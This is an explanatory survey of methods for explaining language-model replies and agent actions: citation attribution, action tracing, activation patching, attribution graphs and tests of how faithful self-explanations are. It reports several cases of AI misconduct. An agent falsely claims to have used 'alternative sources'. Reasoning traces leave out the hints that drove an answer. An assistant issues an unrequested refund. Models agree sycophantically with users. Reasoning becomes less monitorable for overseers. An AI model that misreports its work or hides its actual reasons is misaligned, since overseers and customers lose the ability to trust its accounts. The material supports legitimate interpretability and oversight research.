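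4. Convert the probability to g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. This quantity has no upper or lower limit, so a plain sum can approximate it better.
5. Find the weights that minimize

Σ_v [g(v) − b − Σ_j w_j v_j]² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

Here v_j is 1 if the variant keeps source j and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and w_j is the score of source j. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which sets most of the scores to exactly zero, and λ controls its strength. The procedure is essentially LIME with sentences instead of words, except that it doesn't give extra weight to variants close to the original.

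The penalty makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the effect. Leave-one-out would have needed a run for each sentence, but ContextCite needed 32. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so a much longer context needs only a few more runs.

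Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that an explanation takes 32 times as much computation as the reply. The 32 runs, each on a different variant of the context, can take place at the same time, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the reply. An operator who has stored the context can also wait until somebody asks for an explanation. But the method needs the model's output probabilities, because it scores the original statement again under each variant. If a provider returns only text, the engineer gets 32 new replies, probably in different words, and has to judge which of them make the same statement.

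Random removal works better when two pages both give the delivery time. About a quarter of the variants lack both pages, so the fitted weights can reflect how improbable the answer becomes without them. If we use the invented probabilities above, make all four combinations equally common and apply no penalty, the help page gets a weight of 1.89 and the terms get 1.82. The sum is still a rough description, since it predicts a probability of 0.92 with both pages and 0.21 with neither, whereas the model returned 0.82 and 0.10.

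Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble when many sources contain the same information. If five passages gave the delivery time, on average only one variant in 32 would lack all five, and more than a third of 32-variant sets would include none. They suggest keeping a few variants out of the fit and checking whether the weights predict them, which would reveal some of these failures.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," the "he" becomes John if the sentence about Charlie is removed. Earlier sentences of the reply can hide a source too, much as generated tokens did in Nguyen's tests. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, tracing may find no source for his age.

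In tests on two small open models, removing the sources that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of a statement at least as much as removing those that rival methods picked. A rival method that added up the model's attention weights did almost as well on one model but badly on the other, so attention weights are not a reliable substitute. When testers hid instructions in documents to hijack the reply, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

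### Is a citation evidence of influence?

Many assistants display a numbered link to a document beside each statement, and a reader may assume the link was found by tracing what caused the statement. Usually the model generated the number as text, like the rest of the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. If a model misreads a help page, for example, the page caused the resulting statement, but no source supports it.

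Conversely, a model can answer from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the context before the model answers.) They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany may cite a page that says so, but it probably didn't need the page. The reader sees the same citation whether or not the model used the page. Some systems search for a supporting document after the answer exists, so those citations can't describe how the answer came about.

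It is uncertain how often models do this. Wallat and colleagues found post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model and added a control. They gave the model five passages and a question, appended four consecutive words from a sentence of its answer to a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

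The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The planted words caused these moves, since the model reproduces its original answer when the context is unaltered. The earlier experiment's 57% may be too high because it had no such control and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, though the two experiments also used different models. Khan and Bhuyan then tested three models that other developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it was built from, and one did slightly worse on the web questions.

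Khan and Bhuyan concede a more charitable reading, that a model citing the altered passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are there. They didn't check the cases by hand. This defence seems weak in the Ledger case, because a passage that ends "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't state which part he plays. The test also doesn't show why other citations didn't change. A model may keep citing the right article because it used it, or because the article still matches the answer best.

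A citation is therefore evidence that the document agrees with the statement, provided somebody has checked, but not that the model relied on the document. Agreement is often what the customer needs. If she wants to know whether a new card takes five working days, the bank's terms answer her question even if the model never used them. The citation alone is weak evidence of why the assistant told her so, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal influence of cited documents as an unverified assumption. The difference also matters to the bank when it changes the delivery time on its help page to seven days. An answer that depended on the page should change too, but an answer from the model's training may stay at five with the same link beside it.

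### From replies to actions

A tool call is text too, so an engineer can ask how probable the call would have been with a different history. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an assistant that issues a refund to a customer who asked only about a delayed shipment. The software reports no error and the customer may well be pleased, so there is no failure for failure-tracing tools to trace. The cause is an entry in the assistant's memory, which records that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

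Their method replays the history one component at a time, a component being a message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a piece of the model's own reasoning. Each component C_i gets as its score the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the action a:

g_i = log p(a | C₁, …, C_i) − log p(a | C₁, …, C_{i−1})

In an invented example, the refund has a probability of 0.02 after the customer's question, 0.60 once the memory is added and 0.63 after the shipping status. The memory then scores 3.40 and the shipping status 0.05. Within a high-scoring component, the method ranks sentences by the sum of two quantities. The first is how much the action's log-probability drops when the sentence is removed. The second is the action's log-probability given the sentence alone, minus its log-probability given the history so far.

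Unlike leave-one-out, the replay gives nearly all the credit to the earlier of two components that contain the same information, and almost none to the later one. This suits an engineer who wants to know where something entered the conversation, but it understates the role of a later message that would have been enough on its own.

The refund example is an illustration, not one of the eight conversations that Qian and colleagues tested. In one of those, a financial adviser instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method traces the advice to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped him earn $800. In another, an agent fails to find a report, claims to have used "alternative sources" and writes a training manual anyway. The trace leads back to the user's own description of the report, which is good reason to doubt that the agent used other sources.

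For a numerical test, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences all five marked counted as correct. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the advantage may rest on two cases. The annotators also judged only what looks like a reason to a human reader.

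### One cancellation, several sources

When an airline's assistant cancels a booking, "why?" can have several correct answers even if everyone agrees on the facts. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the question part of the input. In one example conversation, a customer writes that she booked a flight by mistake and gives her booking number. The assistant asks for a reason, restates the request and asks her to reply "yes". She does, and it calls the cancellation tool. If the question is which policy governed the call, the source is a clause in the instructions that requires explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, and the assistant's request and her "yes" are intermediate steps. If the question is where the booking number came from, the source is the message in which she typed it, and the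 policy is irrelevant. A single ranking of influential passages would mix up these answers.

Their test collection, A3Bench, contains 1,396 such questions about simulated conversations, each with one source that counts as correct. A language model drafted the answers and people checked them. The questions are of four kinds, and the table gives the share of correct sources on the 1,041 questions that Liu and colleagues kept for the main test:

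| Question about the action | Number | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy did it rest on? | 269 | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 266 | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 257 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 249 | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All | 1,041 | 64.5% | 60.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest of four commercial models that received the whole conversation and simply had to name the source, though newer models already existed by September 2026. The assistant whose actions were under examination ran on another commercial model, GPT-4.1, whose internals Liu and colleagues could not see. Their system never consults it. Instead, it gives the record to three small open models with two to three billion weights each, in these steps:

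1. Turn the question into a choice between the actual call and an alternative. For the booking number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. For the policy, it is to put off the call and go on meeting any preconditions.
2. Have a small model read the conversation and compute how strongly it prefers the actual call. Do this twice, with the options in both orders, and average the results.
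3. Compute the gradient, which measures how much this preference would change if the vector of each token in the conversation changed slightly.
4. Give more weight to tokens whose vectors resemble those of the question.
5. Combine the tokens' scores for each step of the conversation, correct for length, and rank the steps.

If all three small models rank the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise, a slightly larger open model chooses among their top three candidates. Each small model needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradient, whereas ContextCite and leave-one-out needed about 41 to 64 runs on the same conversations.

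The overall lead of four points is fragile. The 95% intervals for the two results overlap, and reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's questions because another source was also plausible. Without the flagged questions, the system still leads by 70.4% to 67.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is slightly ahead if each of the four kinds counts equally. The differences between the kinds are much larger than the overall lead and probably more informative. For an auditor, the small models are the better choice for finding out which policy applied, but not for tracing a value.

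When they trace a value to the wrong step, they usually pick a later mention of it. In one conversation, a customer won't type her new address and asks the assistant to look it up in her past orders. A tool result supplies the postcode 77242, and the assistant uses it to correct one order and then her account. When asked where the postcode in the account came from, the system returns the correction to the order instead of the tool result. Nearly three quarters of its errors on such questions are later mentions. A text search for the first "77242" would have found the right step, but searching doesn't always work. In another conversation, a booking number first appears in a request to cancel, and the customer only later decides to upgrade that booking. The annotators counted the later message as the source of the upgrade.

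### The record and the model

Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe an action's visible basis in the record, not its cause inside the acting model. They add that a trace doesn't assign responsibility and should support human judgment rather than replace it.

One of their own results shows how wide the gap is. They took conversations in which an open model had acted and compared its actions with the ones the small models chose. Some small models that matched its choices less often than others nevertheless ranked the sources better than the acting model itself did under the same method. A better trace from a model that would have acted differently can't rely on anything peculiar to the acting model's own processing, so it is picking out what in the record is relevant to the action, much as a careful human reader would.

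A trace of the record is still useful. If the assistant cancelled the wrong booking, it matters a great deal whether the customer typed the wrong number or a tool returned it. If a court asks whether the customer agreed to the cancellation, her "yes" is in the record, whether or not it affected what the model did. The trace is less useful for deciding whether the assistant asked for confirmation because of the policy clause, since its training may have made it ask before any cancellation, even without the clause.

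An engineer can test whether the policy clause made the assistant ask for confirmation by counting how often it asks, without access to the model's probabilities. She reruns the conversation 50 times with the clause and 50 times without it, using simulated tools so that no real booking is lost. Suppose the assistant asks first in 48 runs with the clause and in 47 without it. Its behaviour then complied with the policy but didn't depend on it. If it asked in only 5 of the runs without the clause, the clause clearly made a difference. Neither result would show how the clause leads the model to ask. To find that out, researchers have to intervene in the model's internal computation, for example by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

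## Explaining a reply from inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. It deals with activations, the values a model computes while it processes a particular text. Activations differ from message to message, even though the weights are the same for every customer. At each token position, a Transformer keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds to it. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the scores for the next token.

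Readers can't interpret the individual numbers, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across many numbers. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and at some layer they averaged (4, 1) before the model cancelled a card and (1, 2) before it asked a question first. The difference, (3, −1), is a direction that seems to stand for cancelling, but it might instead track something that tends to accompany cancelling, such as short messages. Activation patching can show whether the vector affects the output.

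### One verb and a tool call

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used patching to study how a model chooses between calling a tool and answering in text, a choice that an assistant with tools faces at every turn. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their prompt describes a tool for writing files, gives the format for calling it, and ends with a programming task. When the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py", the model calls the tool. Replacing only "Save" with "Explore" makes it answer in text. They built 500 such pairs of prompts from five action verbs, such as "write", and five verbs for talk or study, such as "discuss". They kept only pairs in which the swap changed the model's choice, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often a single verb determines that choice in ordinary use.

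To patch a pair, they ran the model on the "write" prompt and stored the vector entering layer 24 at the last position. They then ran the "discuss" prompt, replaced the vector at the same place with the stored one, and ran the remaining layers. The model now called the tool on all 200 prompts set aside for testing. In earlier layers, patching had worked at the position of the verb instead, so the information moves from the verb to the end of the prompt by layer 24.

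The 100% is less striking than it looks, because the stored vector carries everything the model has computed at that position. After the last layer, patching would succeed by definition. Gong and colleagues' next test is stricter. They averaged the difference between the two vectors over 300 other pairs:

μ = average of [h("write" prompt) − h("discuss" prompt)]

Here h is the vector at the last position entering layer 24. Adding this "tool-call vector" to the "discuss" prompts in the test set made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call. In a separate check, adding a random vector of the same length produced a call in 18.7% of cases, and subtracting one left 97.7% of the calls in place.

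The vector came from short coding prompts, so it might have captured something peculiar to them. Gong and colleagues tested it on simulated conversations with a phone company's customers, each with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the 199 tool calls the model would otherwise have made. Adding it produced a tool call on 70.0% of the 200 turns where the model would otherwise have answered in text. With a random vector, these figures were 1.5% and 0%.

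The vector clearly matters in long conversations too, but the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls after its removal. Something else in a long conversation may also support the call, or the subtraction may have been too weak, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. The results also vary between the seven models in the study, each of which had its own vector. Subtracting the vector stopped 97.0% of calls in the larger Qwen3-14B, while adding it in Qwen3.5-4B produced a call on only 7.5% of text turns.

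### Where the tendency to call comes from

It would be natural to assume that "write" triggers the call. Gong and colleagues found that most of the push comes from the operator's part of the prompt. They removed pieces of it and measured the probability of a call for neutral verbs, such as "handle" and "consider", and for verbs such as "discuss":

| What the operator's part contains | Neutral verb | "Discuss" and similar |
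|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| The same without the call format | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| The same without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The instructions on how to format a tool call are enough to make a call nearly certain, whatever verb the request uses. The tool description makes the model sensitive to the request's wording, so a verb such as "discuss" suppresses the call. The tendency to call the tool depends on there being a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls.

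The suppression develops mostly in layers 20 to 23. Gong and colleagues broke down part of the calculation there into 655,360 features, which are directions that a separate, simpler network learned to identify. Many of the features that are more active after "discuss" push against the tool-call vector. When they switched off the five strongest of these, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the unchanged "discuss" prompts.

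Verbs such as "write" do have some effect. The model called the tool in 100% of cases when the request asked for an action, but in 32.3% when it saw the task text with no verb. Features that are more active after "write" also account for about a third of the measured difference between the two kinds of prompt, though features that are more active after "discuss" contributed more in all seven models.

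If a bank's assistant worked this way, "because you wrote 'cancel'" would only partly explain a cancellation. A fuller explanation would be that the format of the bank's own prompt made some action likely, and nothing in the customer's message suppressed it.

This case is unusually easy to analyze because a single token shows which choice the model made. In Qwen3-8B, a tool call opens with a special marker and a text reply opens with an ordinary word, so the researchers can treat the choice as a two-class classification and follow only one score at one position. A refusal is harder to analyze this way because it can begin with "I'm sorry", "Unfortunately" or the customer's name. Even for tool calls, the method covers only the choice to make one. The model generates the tool's name and inputs afterwards, and Gong and colleagues didn't study errors in those, such as cancelling the debit card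 instead of the credit card.

### Graphs of how a token came about

In March 2025, Anthropic published a more general method that starts from any output token and traces it back through the layers. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps that led to that token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

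Besides attention, a Transformer layer contains a block of simple units called neurons, which processes the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be unreadable. The method therefore works on a substitute:

1. Train a replacement model in which features take over from the neurons. Only a small number of features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million of them.
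2. Run the prompt. Wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, add an error term so that both give exactly the same output. Keep the attention weights from the original run fixed.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output token. The contribution is the feature's activity times the strength of the connection, A = a · w.
4. Remove the parts that contribute little. This typically leaves a tenth of the features while the graph explains about 20% less of the output.
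5. Read texts in which each remaining feature is active, give it a label, and combine features with related meanings into groups by hand.
6. Strengthen or weaken a group in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the replacement model is only an approximation. Without error terms, the best replacement for a small test model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts, though the set left out the easiest ones. Even with error terms, the two models could compute the same output in different ways.

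Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

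Lindsey and colleagues estimate in their paper that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though Pafla and colleagues' critique of the method gives the figure as 35%. The published examples are successes, and each captures only a small part of what the model does.

For a bank's assistant, the more serious limit may be that each graph explains only one token. A trained analyst usually takes one to two hours to understand a successful graph, before any follow-up tests. At that speed, a 60-token reply would take 60 to 120 hours. An engineer would therefore pick the few tokens that matter, such as "cancelled", but the important step can come well before the token she picks. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues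 suppressed those features there, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". They found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined.

The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one part of the context and not another. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for the answer "B" shows that the letter belonged to the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The same problem would probably arise if a customer with two cards typed "cancel it". A graph might show that the credit card in the context led to "credit" in the reply, without showing why the model picked that card.

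The standard graph shows only active features, which leaves another gap when a reply depends on inactive ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. When a question concerns a famous name, other features suppress them and the model answers. This resembles the tool-call case, where one part of the prompt creates a tendency and another removes it. An engineer who wants to know why the model made up an answer needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out. She can look for them by comparing a prompt that contains a famous name with one that contains an invented name.

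### Reading activations as words

A newer approach skips the graph and turns activations directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the vector at one position would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones, and they average the result over a thousand texts:

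J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

They then multiply a particular activation h by J and convert the result into token scores with the model's usual last step:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

W is the table of weights that turns a final vector into token scores, and norm rescales the vector. The activation tends to make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring tokens, now or later, across many contexts. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the activation's effect in any one text.

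The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". For fabricated search results, it showed words such as "fake" and "injection", the latter referring to text planted to hijack a model. A bank could use such a readout to check whether its assistant had registered a document as suspicious before acting on it. The readout has the advantage of not relying on the model's account of itself, since a model's description of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how it added them.

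This kind of readout still covers only part of what produces a reply. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, the model gave French as the passage's language and the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The part of the activations that the lens can put into words accounts for less than 10% of their variance in any layer, and Anthropic reports that speaking fluently and recalling simple facts don't depend on that part. The lens may therefore help explain what the model took a document to be, but probably not why it wrote "sorry to hear that".

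In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic invited the outside commentary, in which Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicates some of the findings on an open model.

### Whose concepts are they?

Pafla and colleagues object that the concepts in such explanations come from the researchers, who have to decide which features belong together and that a given group means "Texas". They borrow a warning from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith that people impose their own categories on a system and then think they discovered them there. In their view, language models perform well partly because they don't rely on a small set of human categories, so an explanation that sorts the calculation into such categories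 may misdescribe it.

Ameisen and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They looked for a feature that makes Haiku produce the word "during" and tested twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve. Anyone who labels a group of features "say 'during'" is therefore combining features that the method didn't identify as a unit. They also mislabelled features in a study of addition, where they could check every case. Judging from example texts, one feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labelling to be harder for subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic.

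The usual reply is that interventions test the labels. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the groups. If the labels "Texas" and "California" matched nothing in the model, swapping the two groups would be unlikely to change its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The tool-call vector depends even less on labels, because Gong and colleagues computed it from a difference in behaviour. Subtracting it also stopped 93.1% of 160 calls on requests that contained none of their verbs, such as "Is it true that …?"

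Interventions vary in what they prove, though. Lindsey and colleagues used a technique that guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Those effects are therefore not evidence, so the researchers rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after the intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

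Strong enough steering can also disrupt a model without revealing anything about it. When Gong and colleagues increased the strength by half, a random vector stopped 73.8% of the tool calls on verb-free requests in Qwen3.5-9B, while the tool-call vector stopped all of them. The second result is therefore much less impressive than it would have seemed without the random control.

The interventions counter the claim that the researchers merely read their own ideas into the model. Something in Haiku plays the role that the label "Texas" describes in the Dallas prompt. But a successful swap doesn't show that the label is accurate for other prompts, and one of the Texas features responds specifically to the state's law and government. An engineer who only wants to stop unwanted tool calls can ignore whether a label is accurate, since the vector has the same effect whatever it is called. Accuracy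 matters more for an explanation in words, because the customer would see only the labels.

### What a customer could do with the result

A customer whose card the assistant cancelled couldn't produce any of these explanations herself, because doing so requires the model's weights, the stored context and considerable expertise. Some of the tools are free for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that builds attribution graphs for popular open models and a website for exploring them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work. Only the provider could analyze a closed model this way.

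Suppose an expert examined the customer's conversation and found, as Gong and colleagues did, that the call format made an action likely and her message did nothing to suppress it. The customer could then argue that the bank's prompt contributed to the cancellation and ask the bank to change the prompt or require confirmation in code. She could have made much the same argument without anyone looking inside the model, because rerunning the conversation without the call format would reveal the format's influence. The internal analysis adds an account of how her words failed to stop the call. It doesn't show whether the cancellation was justified or give her the kind of control over the system that Pafla and colleagues consider essential to explanation.

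The bank could also defend itself by reporting that it had analysed the model in this way and found nothing wrong. That would be weak evidence. In discussing audits for hidden goals and deception, Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the part of the calculation that matters.

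## The reasons a system gives for its own replies

If an assistant cancels a customer's card, she can ask it why. She will nearly always get a fluent answer, perhaps that she had reported the card lost and that lost cards carry a risk of fraud. Such an answer is a self-explanation, a model's account in words of its own reply or action. She gets it in seconds and in her own language, can ask a follow-up question, and needs neither an expert nor the model's weights. But the explanation may be false, and she couldn't tell that from what is on her screen.

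### The answer to "why?" is another reply

The software handles her question like any other message, so the answer is one more generated reply. If c is the original context, y the output that cancelled the card and q her question, the explanation e is a draw from

P(e | c, y, q)

This expression does not depend on whether e is true. If an engineer had typed the cancellation into the record by hand, the model would probably still produce reasons for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used this behavior to prepare an experiment. They asked ChatGPT why an answer to a factual question was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting each of the twelve wrong answers, and only three of those paragraphs contradicted themselves.

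Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues conclude in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model's self-explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. They argue that the model generates these explanations by the same process as its decisions and has no information about that process. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a customer who asks "Was it because I'm overdrawn?" may get a yes even if that wasn't the reason.

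Through self-attention, a model that is generating an explanation can draw on vectors it computed at earlier positions, including the ones that led to "cancel". Some trace of the original calculation is therefore available, so the claim that the model has no information about it is slightly too strong. Researchers have to test whether the model uses this trace to answer the question.

A system seems to have no access to at least one part of the process that produces its replies, the random choice between possible words. If a random draw decided between "cancel" and "freeze", an accurate explanation would mention the draw. An assistant that froze the card will more likely say that freezing is the safer first step, and it could have defended a cancellation just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge the temperature at which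 they had generated a text. The models did no better than chance, and no better than when they judged another model's text.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many current models generate reasoning, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This text is in the context when the model produces the answer, so it can affect the answer, whereas an explanation given afterwards cannot. To test whether a trace has an effect, an engineer can alter a sentence in it, such as "The customer has lost her card, so I should cancel it," and see whether the model still cancels the card.

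A trace that influences the answer may still describe the decision badly. The same opaque calculation produces both the trace and the answer, and the model can use something in the context that the trace leaves out. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which traces without any clear meaning still led to correct answers. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be generated summaries instead of the actual traces.

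Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model for an explanation can change how accurately it decides. If a bank turns on reasoning so that the model can explain a cancellation, the model may end up explaining a decision it would not otherwise have made.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the best-known test of stated reasoning, researchers put the same question to a model with and without a cue that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, the cue made a difference, and a faithful account should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used such cues in 2023 and found that the stated reasoning did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often newer reasoning models acknowledge a hint they have used, and found that they do not always do so.

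The design is strong because the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer, which is rare in this field. It shows that an account left something out, but not that the rest is wrong. It also works only on models whose answers change in response to the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the cue affects newer models less and less, which leaves the test with little to measure. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an overseer reading it was less able to detect problems.

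Other tests delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider these tests unreliable for language models. Even a missing comma can change an output, so a change after a deletion may have nothing to do with the deleted word's meaning. Models may also keep labelling a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling, in which case the model was relying on something other than the words its explanation cited. Rerunning the lost-wallet conversation once is therefore a weak test of the assistant's account, and an engineer would need many runs with several wordings.

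### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

Studying a model's internals lets researchers compare its explanation with its computation more directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the units, carry the one and add the tens.

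That description is a good justification of 95, and anyone can check it, but it is wrong as a causal account. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method, and learned to perform addition separately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists such misdescribed calculations among the common failures of models' reports about themselves.

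The same could easily be true of a bank's assistant. Its training data surely contain many explanations of why banks cancel lost cards, and the model can reproduce one regardless of what made it output the cancellation command.

### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need to find the real cause. If an explanation states how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They ran the test as follows:

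1. Give a model a case, such as a patient's details, and ask for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. Find a similar real case in the same data, one that differs in at most two features in most of the datasets.
3. Have a language model that acts as predictor guess the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Get the first model's actual answer and score both predictions.

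Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the predictor is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, and the NSG is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The results were similar when the predictors saw the reasoning trace instead of the explanation meant for users. The NSG varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Part of the shortfall is due to random variation in the models' answers, which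 no explanation could predict. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, the highest score possible given this variation was 77.8%, so most of the shortfall has another source.

In roughly 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. An observer who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Each model answered each case only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

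This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain real information about a model's decisions, but it comes from short cases with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem. They also say that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A customer whose card has been cancelled cannot tell from an average whether the explanation she received is one of the misleading ones.

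### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

A system's explanation of its answer could help a predictor even if it doesn't come from self-knowledge, because perhaps any sensible explanation of the same answer would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the contrary view the privileged access hypothesis. On this view, a model can, with suitable prompting, report facts about its own computation that an outsider could not reliably infer from its behaviour.

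To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The figures are the NSG, averaged over three models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

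In all five families, models explained their own answers better than other models did, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the same table shows that the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, although those models had no information about the first model except its answer. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction is apparently general knowledge of why someone would give that answer.

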